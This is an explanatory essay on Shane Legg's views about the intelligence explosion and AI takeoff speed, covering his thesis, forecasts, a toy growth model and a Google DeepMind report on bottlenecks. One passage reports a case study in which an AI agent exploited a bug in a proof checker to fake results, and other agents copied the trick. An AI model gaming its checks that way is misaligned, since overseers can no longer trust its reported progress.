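# Shane Legg on the intelligence explosion and the speed of AI takeoff

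## Legg's statements and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more with the next ones. Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. Some researchers expect the transition to take days, others decades, and some doubt it will happen. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has written and spoken about the subject since 2008, when most of his field regarded it as science fiction.

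Legg started his doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that would need infinite computing power to run. Legg (2008) defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June of that year. It covers what such agents could and could not do, and its last chapter discusses whether anyone might build a real one. As a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) writes that they founded it in the summer of 2010 with the aim of replicating human intelligence. Legg was chief scientist until April 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. He has been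 the merged company's Chief AGI Scientist since then, as TIME reported. He came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 and helped to popularise it, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

### Good's argument

In the thesis Legg quoted an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Legg's later remarks on takeoff all bear on one part of it or another. It has three steps:

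1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good's conclusion, which he thought unquestionable, depends on the unstated assumption that each generation improves enough at design to produce a further improvement. If good designs become harder to find faster than the designers get better, the improvements dwindle and eventually stop.

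Good's argument also leaves out two things that matter more for understanding Legg. Good gave no timescale, so his three steps could take a weekend or a century. He also started from a machine already far more intelligent than any person, so he didn't explain how to get there from a machine that only matches a person. Most of Legg's own opinions are about that stage.

Legg's quotation also omits Good's final proviso, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes the full sentence. The omission matters little, since Legg went on to discuss the dangers at some length.

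### What counts as AGI, and what counts as more

In October 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, asked Legg how to measure progress towards AGI. Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of mental task people ordinarily manage, and perhaps others. To pass his test, a machine must first match human scores on a very broad suite of tasks. People then try hard to find ordinary things it still cannot do. If they find nothing, Legg would call it AGI for practical purposes, but it fails if they find even one striking gap. His example of such a gap at the time was episodic memory, the ability to hear someone's name once and recall it the next day.

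Legg had earlier tried for a definition with no people in it. The thesis contains a universal measure of intelligence, which later writers call the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simple environments count most. K is uncomputable, so the formula can't be used directly. K also depends on a "reference machine", roughly the programming language used to measure the program's length, and the theory gives no rule for choosing one. Legg told Patel that because of this free parameter, he came to see human intelligence, in the kind of world humans live in, as the natural reference point.

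On the universal scale, intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the top, and the human level is not a special point. People use it as a landmark because it matters to them. For takeoff, this means the definition gives no reason to expect progress to stall or suddenly leap at human level.

By late 2025 Legg was splitting AGI into two stages. As described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole human range, including feats like devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable than either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg as last author, defines ASI as a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of experts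 in virtually every domain. As an indication of scale, the report suggests a group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and an ASI should finish the same work at least ten times faster. A system that matches experts in every domain but does not exceed them falls between the report's definitions of AGI and ASI.

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in Good's third step. The term often covers more than a program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues include any mechanism by which AI contributes to better AI, from fully automating the research down to producing better training data. An assistant that saves a laboratory's engineers a few hours a week would be a weak case.

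These definitions matter in disputes over whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. Legg disagreed with both men in a *Financial Times* interview, which the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). OpenAI's standard is the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work, and in Legg's view Astra did not meet even that. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one.

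### The record in order of date

Legg's statements come from very different settings, and several that commentators might cite on takeoff do not address its speed at all.

- June 2008, the thesis. Legg argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, and that a much larger machine would follow the first truly intelligent one "shortly thereafter", but he gave no date for the first and no figure for the gap. His abstract, in USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of the defence, describes this ending as "more speculative" than the rest.
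- 2011, a Q&A by email with Alexander Kruel, who was surveying AI researchers about risk. Kruel asked for the probability that a human-level machine would make itself massively superhuman within hours, within days or within five years; Legg discussed who would do the improving and declined to give a number.
- October 2023, the Patel interview. Legg talked about definitions, missing abilities, how to make very capable systems ethical, and when AGI would arrive. The interview contains no estimate of takeoff speed.
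- October 2023, a conversation on stage at TED. Legg and Anderson (2023), in *The transformative potential of AGI*, took up the arrival of AGI, the world after it and how to build it safely, and TED's description does not list the speed of any later rise among the topics.
- December 2025, the Google DeepMind podcast with Hannah Fry, in the episode *The arrival of AGI* (2025). Legg set out the stages above and put three to six years between minimal and full AGI, an interval that ends inside the human range and so is not an estimate of the time to ASI.
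- June 2026, with a revision in November, *From AGI to ASI*. The fourteen authors discuss routes to superintelligence and what might slow each one, and hold that nobody can yet forecast the pace reliably. It is good evidence of what Legg was willing to sign, and weaker evidence of what he would say alone.
- September 2026, the *Financial Times* remarks. These came as Google DeepMind opened an institute to study life after AGI, a launch covered by Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*; Legg is one of its three heads. He said that capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety, which is a comment on the present pace and not on what follows AGI.

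### When, as opposed to how fast

Legg's best-known forecast covers only when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. In 2011 he told Kruel that it had a 10% chance of existing by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. At the end of that year he restated the forecast on his blog as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, in a passage that Patel later read back to him. A log-normal curve peaks early and has a long tail, which suits an event that could easily come late but cannot already have happened.

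The two versions are not quite consistent. Counted from 2011, a log-normal curve with that mean and mode has its midpoint around 2027 and reaches 90% by about 2036, some fourteen years before the date he had given Kruel. The versions agree more closely on the middle of the forecast than on its tail, and the exact year probably means little for either.

His blog post also included a nearer prediction, which allows a partial check on his forecasting. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019, so he was wrong, though not wildly so for a prediction made in 2011. The closest match is probably DeepMind's own Gato, which appeared in 2022 and handled text, images, video games and robot control, but not sound.

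Legg then kept his estimate of 50% by 2028, repeating it to Patel in 2023 and to Fry in 2025. According to 凤凰网, he still held it in September 2026, by then for minimal AGI specifically. He has more or less described himself as never having changed his mind, but the same figure is a much bolder claim with two years to go than with seventeen. A smooth curve through Kruel's three points from 2011 puts a little over 40% of the probability before September 2026. Legg thought that AGI had not arrived by then, so the curve would leave only something like a 10 to 15% chance of seeing it by the end of 2028, well below his 50%.

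Some of that difference presumably reflects what Legg saw between the two forecasts, but the 2026 forecast may also concern an easier target than the 2011 one. Legg complained to Kruel that "human level" was a vague term, and minimal AGI is the lowest level on his later scale.

These numbers do not imply any particular speed of takeoff. Someone could put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% and expect superintelligence either a week or fifty years after AGI arrives.

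### The reasoning behind the date

In the Patel interview, Legg traced the forecast to reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. He built the forecast on two premises from the book, that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

If compute and data are both growing that quickly, an algorithm that can use ever more of them becomes increasingly valuable. People therefore have a strong incentive to look for one, and Legg thought they would very likely succeed. Once they have it, it gets more out of each unit of data and compute, which makes both worth more and leads investors to pay for more of them. More compute in turn makes a large body of data more useful, because someone can train on all of it.

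Legg arrived at his date by extrapolating trends. He expected that some time in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on considerably more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he guessed that big things would start to happen then. By 2023 he thought this step had been taken, and that a number of years of research would probably clear the obstacles he still saw. He also said he would not be surprised to be wrong, since research often runs into unexpected problems.

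In his thesis, Legg supported the compute premise with a standard rough estimate for the human cortex. It has 10^14 synapses, each carrying about 100 signals a second, which gives 10^16 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 could perform a tenth of that. Legg reckoned that if the estimate was a hundred times too low, the wait for a powerful enough machine would be ten years.

The argument is plausible, and the part about data held up well. Its weak point is the step from "people will look for scalable algorithms" to "those algorithms will amount to AGI", which rests on a judgement about how much is left to discover. People could have a strong incentive to look for such algorithms and still not find them within the decade.

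Legg's positive feedback loop works differently from Good's. In Good's loop, the machine is the designer, and each round makes it more capable. In Legg's, human researchers do the designing throughout, and each round makes their tools and materials more valuable, which draws in more money. This loop would run just as well if no machine ever contributed an idea to AI research. Legg's arrival forecast therefore does not depend on recursive self-improvement, and the arrival of minimal AGI on his schedule would not by itself show that Good was right about what happens next.

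## The steps from human-level to superhuman AI

Legg's argument that machines will surpass human intelligence has changed little since 2008. He starts from a definition of intelligence in which the human level is one point among many, then compares brains and computers as physical objects. He said much less about who would take machines past that level, and his clearest answer is two sentences in a 2011 email.

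### The closing chapter of the thesis

In the last chapter of the thesis, Legg wanted only to show that nobody could completely discount superintelligent machines. He thought that if they were even slightly likely, people ought to study them seriously.

Legg first argued against the common belief that machines can never outdo their programmers because they only do what they are told. Programs already played chess and backgammon better than anyone alive, including the people who wrote them, and checkers programs could play a provably perfect game. These examples refute the belief as stated, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence, since each program could do only one thing. Legg also argued against the idea that people have something no machine could have, such as a non-physical consciousness. He called this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things are animated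 by a special force.

If the brain is a machine, Legg thought, it is certainly not the most intelligent one that could exist. He added that building a better one might still be beyond us. He discussed several ways in which someone might manage it:

- Theory: researchers might find a practical, scaled-down version of AIXI.
- Brain simulation: they might copy the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which has much the same structure throughout and so may use one learning mechanism everywhere. Legg cited an experiment in which researchers rewired a newborn ferret's brain so that the visual area received sound, and the area learned to process it.
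- Artificial evolution: they might breed intelligent programs. They could skip the three billion years that nature took to reach multicellular life, and select for intelligence directly, which nature never did.

He could not estimate the odds of success for any of these. His claim was only that it wasn't obvious they would all fail.

In a very short passage on self-improvement, Legg wrote that a much larger and more powerful machine would "for sure" follow the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, and that this would lead to Good's intelligence explosion. He gave no argument for this certainty. He thus put two events before Good's starting point, the demonstration and then the larger machine. He didn't say who would build the larger machine, but he probably had people in mind, since a convincing demonstration tends to get people to spend money.

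### Intelligence as a scale, and as power

Legg drew his definition of intelligence from a long survey of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. Most of these definitions described an individual trying to succeed at something in surroundings it doesn't fully know. He condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The universal measure Υ is the mathematical version of this statement.

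To show how the scale works, Legg ranked some simple agents on it. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation does better, and one with a longer memory does better still. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks above these. Legg used a playground slide to illustrate the difference. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives none until the ride down, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs.

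Legg did not know where to put people on this scale. He suspected that human brains are quite specialised, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might already compare well with them. A designer who keeps improving an agent therefore has no particular reason to stop at the human level. But nobody could build AIXI, so its place at the top of the scale doesn't show how far above people a real machine could rise.

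Legg also uses the definition in the chapter to argue that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", because it could by definition achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He thought that power amplifies its holder's intentions, so the result could be a disaster or an age of unmatched prosperity.

"By definition" is too strong here, because a high Υ score doesn't guarantee power in the real world. Υ gives simple environments the most weight, so a program that can only predict endless strings of zeros or ones scores higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, a result that Legg admitted was counterintuitive. Real-world power also requires access to money, equipment and people's cooperation. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, are more careful on this point. They write that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing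 nor all-powerful, since it would still have to wait for experiments that it couldn't simulate, and building things takes time and energy.

Legg advised preparing early. He argued that ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, and that even racial and gender equality took centuries of debate. If people waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, they would have no time to think the issues through. By 2011 he was less sure how much early work could achieve. He told Kruel that without a concrete understanding of AGI, an abstract analysis of how to make it safe would be very shaky.

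### The brain and the data centre

Legg makes his physical argument in the thesis and again, with newer figures, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Hannah Fry asked whether AI could eventually make scientific discoveries beyond those people have made. He thought it would, and compared a brain with a data centre in four respects.

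| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio in 2025 | Ratio in the 2008 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million | 400,000 |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | roughly 1 million | none given |
| Signalling frequency | 100 hertz, perhaps 200 | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million | 20 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 10 million | 4 million |

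The thesis figures differ slightly because Legg then put the brain's power use at 25 watts and its signal speed at 75 metres a second, and compared it with a 10-megawatt supercomputer and with chips running at 4 billion hertz. In the podcast he put the gap at six, seven or perhaps eight orders of magnitude in all four respects at once. He concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit, just as human muscles don't limit how much a crane can lift.

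The conclusion is very likely right, but the ratios make the gap look bigger than it is. Power and weight are inputs, so their ratios show that people can build on a scale that biology never could, but they don't measure what the larger scale achieves. Signals in a data centre also have further to travel. At 30 metres a second, a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in five thousandths of a second. Light crosses a 300-metre building in a millionth of a second, which is 5,000 times quicker, rather than the 10 million times that the speeds alone suggest.

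A rough calculation gives an idea of the room available. The thesis puts the cortex at 10^16 operations a second, or about 5 × 10^14 per watt. Current AI chips manage about 10^12 per watt, so the brain is about 500 times as efficient. A 200-megawatt data centre would then have the raw computing power of about 20,000 brains. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but even if it were that much too low, the data centre would still match about 200 brains. With algorithms as good as the brain's, 20,000 brains' worth of computing power could do the thinking of a large organisation. Genewein and colleagues' illustration of superintelligence has roughly the same headcount, but with expertise and speed that this data centre would not yet have.

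Genewein and colleagues add an advantage that doesn't depend on these ratios. People can copy a program exactly, along with everything it has learned, while every human expert has to learn from the beginning. Legg had made much the same point in 2008, when he wrote that education becomes obsolete once one machine can copy its understanding to another. This is probably a better argument than the one about wires, because no improvement to axons, the brain's wiring, would let people copy what they know.

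None of this shows how quickly AI would go from human-level to superhuman. Most of the hardware gap between computers and brains already existed in 2008, when signals on a chip travelled 4 million times as fast as signals in a brain. Yet no computer was anywhere near human intelligence, because the right algorithms were missing. In the podcast, Legg tied the move to superhuman AI to progress in "our understanding of how to build intelligent systems", which could come quickly or slowly.

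Legg proved in his thesis that an algorithm's power to predict is limited by its own complexity, so no simple algorithm can be extremely powerful. This rules out a short program that becomes superintelligent once it has enough hardware. Very powerful complex algorithms exist, but nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them. Engineers could still build one and find out by testing that it works well. In the podcast, Legg also allowed that some tasks may be so hard to compute that a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people are.

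### Who takes the machine past human level

In the 2011 question about self-improvement, Kruel specified a human-level AGI that ran at human speed and had a very fast internet connection. Legg doubted that the machine itself would do the improving, at least at first. His answer implies this sequence:

1. A team of people builds a human-level AGI and understands how it works.
2. The team scales it up until it is significantly superhuman.
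3. The machine, now more capable than its builders, probably starts to improve itself.

Many discussions of self-improvement instead assume a single program that rewrites its own code with no help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI", whose changes make it better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the strictest mathematical version, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help. Legg knew both ideas well. Schmidhuber co-advised his thesis, which discusses Yudkowsky's work on safety and lists the Gödel machine among several theoretical designs that had not come close to working in practice.

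Legg gave Kruel no reasons for putting the team first, but some are easy to think of. A machine at the human level is about as capable as one person, and most people can't design AI systems. The team has just designed one, and it controls the computers and the budget. If scaling up mostly means buying more hardware, the team doesn't need new ideas from the machine.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the team can copy the machine. If one AGI can do useful AI research, thousands of copies can do a lot of it. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AGI would speed up the research even if no single copy were better at it than a person. People and machines would then take the second step together. Legg's choice between the team and "the machine itself" leaves out this possibility.

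Such a mixed effort could still be recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents and automated tests, as long as each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next. The paper also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't prove that such a process is under way. So Legg's second step could be ordinary engineering or the start of Good's loop, depending on how much the machine contributes.

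Legg's answer also assumes that the team understands its machine. But in his thesis, he argued that people could build a working brain simulation by copying neurons and their connections, without knowing why the result is intelligent. Such a team could run the simulation faster, or run more copies of it, but might not know how to make it more intelligent.

A machine can also pass the human level without anyone redesigning it or rewriting its code. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by training on games against itself, while its underlying design stayed fixed. Board games have clear rules and a definite winner, so this may not carry over to intelligence in general.

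The order matters because a team can decide to stop before scaling up. If Legg is right, there will be a period when people have a human-level AGI to study and have not yet made it more powerful. Studying it would give them the concrete understanding that he thought safety work lacked in 2011. Legg never drew this conclusion himself, and by 2025 he worried that global competition might make it impossible to stop short of superintelligence.

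### From minimal AGI to superintelligence

In the podcast, Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away. If full AGI follows three to six years later, as he estimated, it would arrive between about 2030 and 2033, counting from December 2025.

Legg expected a gap because the builders of a minimal AGI may not yet know all the algorithms that exceptional feats of thought require. This fits his answer to Kruel, since there is still research to do after the machine reaches the ordinary human level.

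Legg gave no interval for the last stage. He expects AI to go far beyond people, but he listed whether it would get there "quickly, slowly, never" among the questions humanity should be thinking about. He also asked, without making a forecast, whether superintelligence might come in "a decade or two decades". If he was counting from the interview, that would mean 2035 to 2045, which is 2 to 15 years after full AGI.

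Progress up to full AGI is gradual. On the thesis's scale, the gap between a typical person and Einstein is presumably small compared with the gap between Einstein and the limits of machine intelligence. A machine that takes three to six years to cross the smaller gap is not undergoing an intelligence explosion, at least at that stage. Its progress could still speed up later, once it was better at AI research than the people who built it.

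That point could also come earlier than the stages suggest. Legg's test for minimal AGI depends on a machine's weakest ability, while self-improvement depends on how good the machine is at AI research. Legg expected AI systems to reach and then exceed professional level in areas such as coding and mathematics while still struggling with simple visual tasks, like counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Such a system could be designing its successors years before it qualified as minimal AGI.

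## What would set the speed of self-improvement

In 2011 Legg declined to give Kruel a probability that a human-level AGI would make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. He wrote that a human team would probably do the first scaling up, that self-improvement from there "could be very fast, could be impossible", and that we just don't know.

Legg explained how an intelligence explosion might be impossible. Intelligence might run into limits of complexity, so that even a theoretically optimal algorithm gains very little from more computing power. Ten times the hardware might then make a perfectly designed machine only slightly more intelligent.

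Asked about badly made AI in the same Q&A, Legg gave a chance of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" that humans would go extinct within a year of something like human-level AI. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The range suggests that he took seriously the possibility of a machine becoming very dangerous within a year. But a machine could be deadly without being massively superhuman, so the range doesn't provide the numbers Kruel wanted on takeoff speed.

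### A toy model

"Very fast" and "impossible" sound like opposite views of what machines are like, but they can come from different values of a single number. A simple equation shows how. It is an illustration, and not Legg's:

dI/dt = I^p

I is the machine's intelligence, which starts at 1, and t is time in years. The exponent p sets how strongly the machine's rate of improvement depends on its current intelligence. It combines two effects: more intelligent machines do better research, and further improvements get harder to find.

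| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.125 years | just under 1 year |

With p = 0.5, the machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and I becomes infinite at year 1. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, and Legg's scale has AIXI at the top, so the equation must stop applying before year 1.

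Legg's worry about diminishing returns corresponds to a low p. If p is −1, the first three doublings take 1.5, 6 and 24 years. The machine keeps improving, but more and more slowly, so an explosion could fairly be called "impossible".

The exponent doesn't determine the timescale. If everything happens a hundred times more slowly, the curve for p = 2 still reaches infinity, but in year 100, and the first doubling takes 50 years. Someone can therefore believe in an intelligence explosion without expecting a fast takeoff.

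It would also be hard to estimate p from the early stages. With p = 0.9 the first doubling takes 0.72 years, and with p = 1.1 it takes 0.67 years, a difference of about two and a half weeks. After ten years, the first machine has reached about 1,000 times its starting level and the second has gone to infinity. Genewein and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. AI speeds up research while research gets harder, and the long-run result depends on the difference between the two rates, which people can't measure reliably at the start.

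### Four pathways to superintelligence

Legg came back to the subject, with thirteen co-authors, in *From AGI to ASI*. They discuss four ways in which AI could get from AGI to superintelligence:

- Scaling: companies keep adding computing power, data and larger models. This is the only pathway with a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate.
- New algorithms: researchers replace or substantially change today's method of training large neural networks, mostly on data that people produced. The authors think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict.
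- Groups of agents: many AGIs work together, as a company or a market does, and achieve things that none of them could do alone.
- Recursive improvement: AI helps to develop better AI.

Progress can happen on all four pathways at once, and an advance on one can speed up the others. For example, if agents in a well-organised group discover a more efficient algorithm, the same hardware can run a larger group. In November 2026 the lead author discussed the four pathways again in an essay, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), and wrote that the subject was moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

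### Three kinds of recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe three kinds of recursive improvement, and compare each with a way in which humans became more capable.

The first kind of self-improvement works through changes to code and designs, including learning algorithms, chips and chip manufacturing methods. The human counterpart is genetic evolution. An AI system can inspect and edit its own code in a way that people could never edit their genes, so the authors think this kind could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since our species appeared.

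The second kind works through data, and its counterpart is culture. When an AI system uses computing power to produce a proof, a software tool or a set of notes, other systems can reuse the result without repeating the work, and developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero improved this way. It used its neural network to guide a search for good moves, then trained the network to predict what the search had found. The improved network then guided the next search to even better moves.

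The third kind is division of labour. Specialists work more efficiently, the group spends the resources it saves on more agents, and a larger group can specialise further. The authors point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every relevant book available to him. They are unsure how much this will matter for AI. Today's AI "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and groups of them gain mostly from working in parallel.

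Weak versions of these loops already exist. AI systems help write research code, tune the settings of training runs and design chips. Another example is AlphaEvolve, which has found new algorithms by having a language model propose programs and an automated search keep the best ones.

Data, software and hardware would probably improve at very different speeds. A group of agents can reuse a proof within seconds, a new learning algorithm may need a long training run before anyone knows if it is better, and a new chip needs a factory. An explosion would therefore probably start with software and data, and reach hardware later.

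AlphaZero is the clearest success among these examples, but it also supports Legg's doubts, because it shows that a self-improvement loop can produce superhuman results without leading to an explosion. The loop took AlphaZero far beyond any human player, and then the gains tailed off. The paper cites it as a case of repeated self-improvement reaching a plateau through diminishing returns.

### How fast computing power grows

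The authors break the speed question into two parts: how much computing power will be available, and how much capability it will buy.

They can give a rough answer to the first part. They measure "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms need only a third as much computing power for the same result. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. They consider this conservative. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving sixfold each year, which would raise the total to 22.5.

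Rising spending accounts for a large part of this growth, but it can't keep increasing by 2.5 times a year for long. Ten years at that rate would multiply spending by about 9,500, turning even $100 billion a year into $950 trillion, several times what the whole world produces. If spending stayed level, effective compute would still grow about 4.5 times a year, which is very fast, and AI could raise that rate by finding better algorithms. The authors think efficiency work at the AI companies may be enough to sustain exponential growth for another decade even if investment slows.

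They have no comparable answer to the second part. Capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, in which case they would grow exponentially. Or each further step might need ten times as much compute as the last, in which case tenfold growth in compute every year would produce only linear progress.

Legg was unsure about something close to this in 2011, and the theory of AIXI gives his doubts some support. Researchers have devised algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve at a steady pace. Practical systems avoid this by searching more cleverly. A strong chess program, for example, examines only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Nobody knows how well such search can work across the full range of problems that a superintelligence would face.

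In 2011 Legg wrote about a single machine, and *From AGI to ASI* adds the possibility of running many copies. Suppose individual models stop improving at the human level, and companies can at first afford to run only 1,000 of them. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, they could run 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five, or 1 million at a hundred times the speed. The authors find it hard to argue that millions or billions of AGIs running much faster than people would not amount to superintelligence.

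I would be hard to call such a group unintelligent, but its advantage would depend on the task.

A job like testing a million chemical compounds is easy to split among copies, but a long proof in which each step depends on the last is not. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. The authors leave open which tasks large groups would be good at and how much of the extra effort would go into coordination.

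### Does research get harder faster than AI gets better?

As a field matures, researchers use up the easy discoveries, and each new one requires more effort. The main example in *From AGI to ASI* comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

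Training 18 times as many people took decades, but artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, an 18-fold increase takes about 1.26 years. A company could achieve the same increase within hours by reassigning computers from other work.

The estimate of 1.26 years is a little low because the authors mean 18 times as many researchers at the same cost, and, as they acknowledge, part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more. Without the growth in spending, the rate is 4.5-fold a year and the 18-fold increase takes about 1.9 years, which hardly changes the argument.

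A more serious problem is that researchers also need to run experiments. In AI research, experiments use the same computers as the artificial researchers would, so a company that used all its computers to run researchers would have none left to test their ideas. The paper limits its claim to the thinking part of research, and concludes that growing difficulty is "perhaps only a minor friction". This seems right for the thinking, but it leaves open how fast the experiments could go.

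### What could slow the loop down

Waiting for experiments would slow even a researcher that thinks at superhuman speed. Genewein and colleagues expect better AI to offset some of this delay by proposing better hypotheses, so fewer experiments are needed, and by simulating some of the experiments.

If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, machines that think instantly would make it only twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, they could make it at most ten times as fast. Of all the bottlenecks, waiting for experiments is the clearest reason to doubt a takeoff within hours, since training a leading model currently takes weeks or months. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeoff within five years, and it wouldn't slow improvements that need no new training run.

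Self-improvement also requires a way to tell which changes are improvements. AlphaZero could use the results of its games. General intelligence has no such test, and once AI surpasses people, they can no longer check its work against their own. The paper calls this the evaluation problem. A system under strong pressure to score well may use up the available tests, or find and exploit a flaw in them.

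They describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. A loop that learned from those scores would have got better at cheating but not at mathematics. But some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

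The authors suggest using AI to create new tests and watch for cheating, or setting open-ended goals like scientific progress. Success at those goals is harder to fake, but feedback on them is rare and slow. The evaluation problem seems to have been added after the report's original June version, because Wallstreetcn's summary of that version, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, lists six bottlenecks and doesn't include it. It may be the most important bottleneck for an explosion, because extra computing power doesn't solve it and can make the cheating worse.

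The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Alexander Lerchner, one of the fourteen authors, suggests that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. The authors think a model trained on as much text as modern models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, a superintelligence would have to learn new concepts from the physical world, and its progress would slow to the pace of experimental science.

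The comparison is a little unfair, because no person got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity alone either. Humanity needed more than two centuries after Newton published his laws to get there. Recent AI proofs of new theorems don't settle whether the barrier is real, since the authors count them as exploration within concepts that people supplied. Even if it is real, they think that large groups of AGIs could go well beyond the human level, and that learning through interaction might remove the barrier.

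Resources could also run short. More computing power takes money, chips, energy and suitable sites, and large clusters lose time moving data between chips. However, AI may earn enough to pay for its own expansion, and better algorithms get more from existing hardware. A shortage could stop progress that relies on scaling alone, but would have less effect on progress that comes mainly from new algorithms.

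Finally, people might decide to slow down, either after an accident or because they foresee one. The authors think this is plausible, but they expect economic and military competition to discourage it, and they consider global coordination difficult, perhaps unrealistic. They also assume that researchers will solve AI safety well enough, which they say is by no means certain. If researchers don't, that could also slow self-improvement, because a laboratory can't make good use of automated researchers that it can't control.

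### Fifteen years after the first answer

Overall, the authors think, with what they call low confidence, that AI is more likely to level off before AGI or pass "relatively smoothly" from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence than to stall exactly at the human level. Such a stall would require several bottlenecks to turn out to be hard limits at once. They also write that nobody can easily dismiss the possibility of reaching superintelligence within the next decade or two.

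Both statements are easy to misread as estimates of takeoff speed. The decade or two is counted from 2026, not from the arrival of AGI, and "relatively smoothly" applies only if recursive improvement doesn't dramatically accelerate progress. The authors can't rule out an intelligence explosion, which they say could make the transition quite rapid. Kruel had asked for the probability of this case, and they don't give one either.

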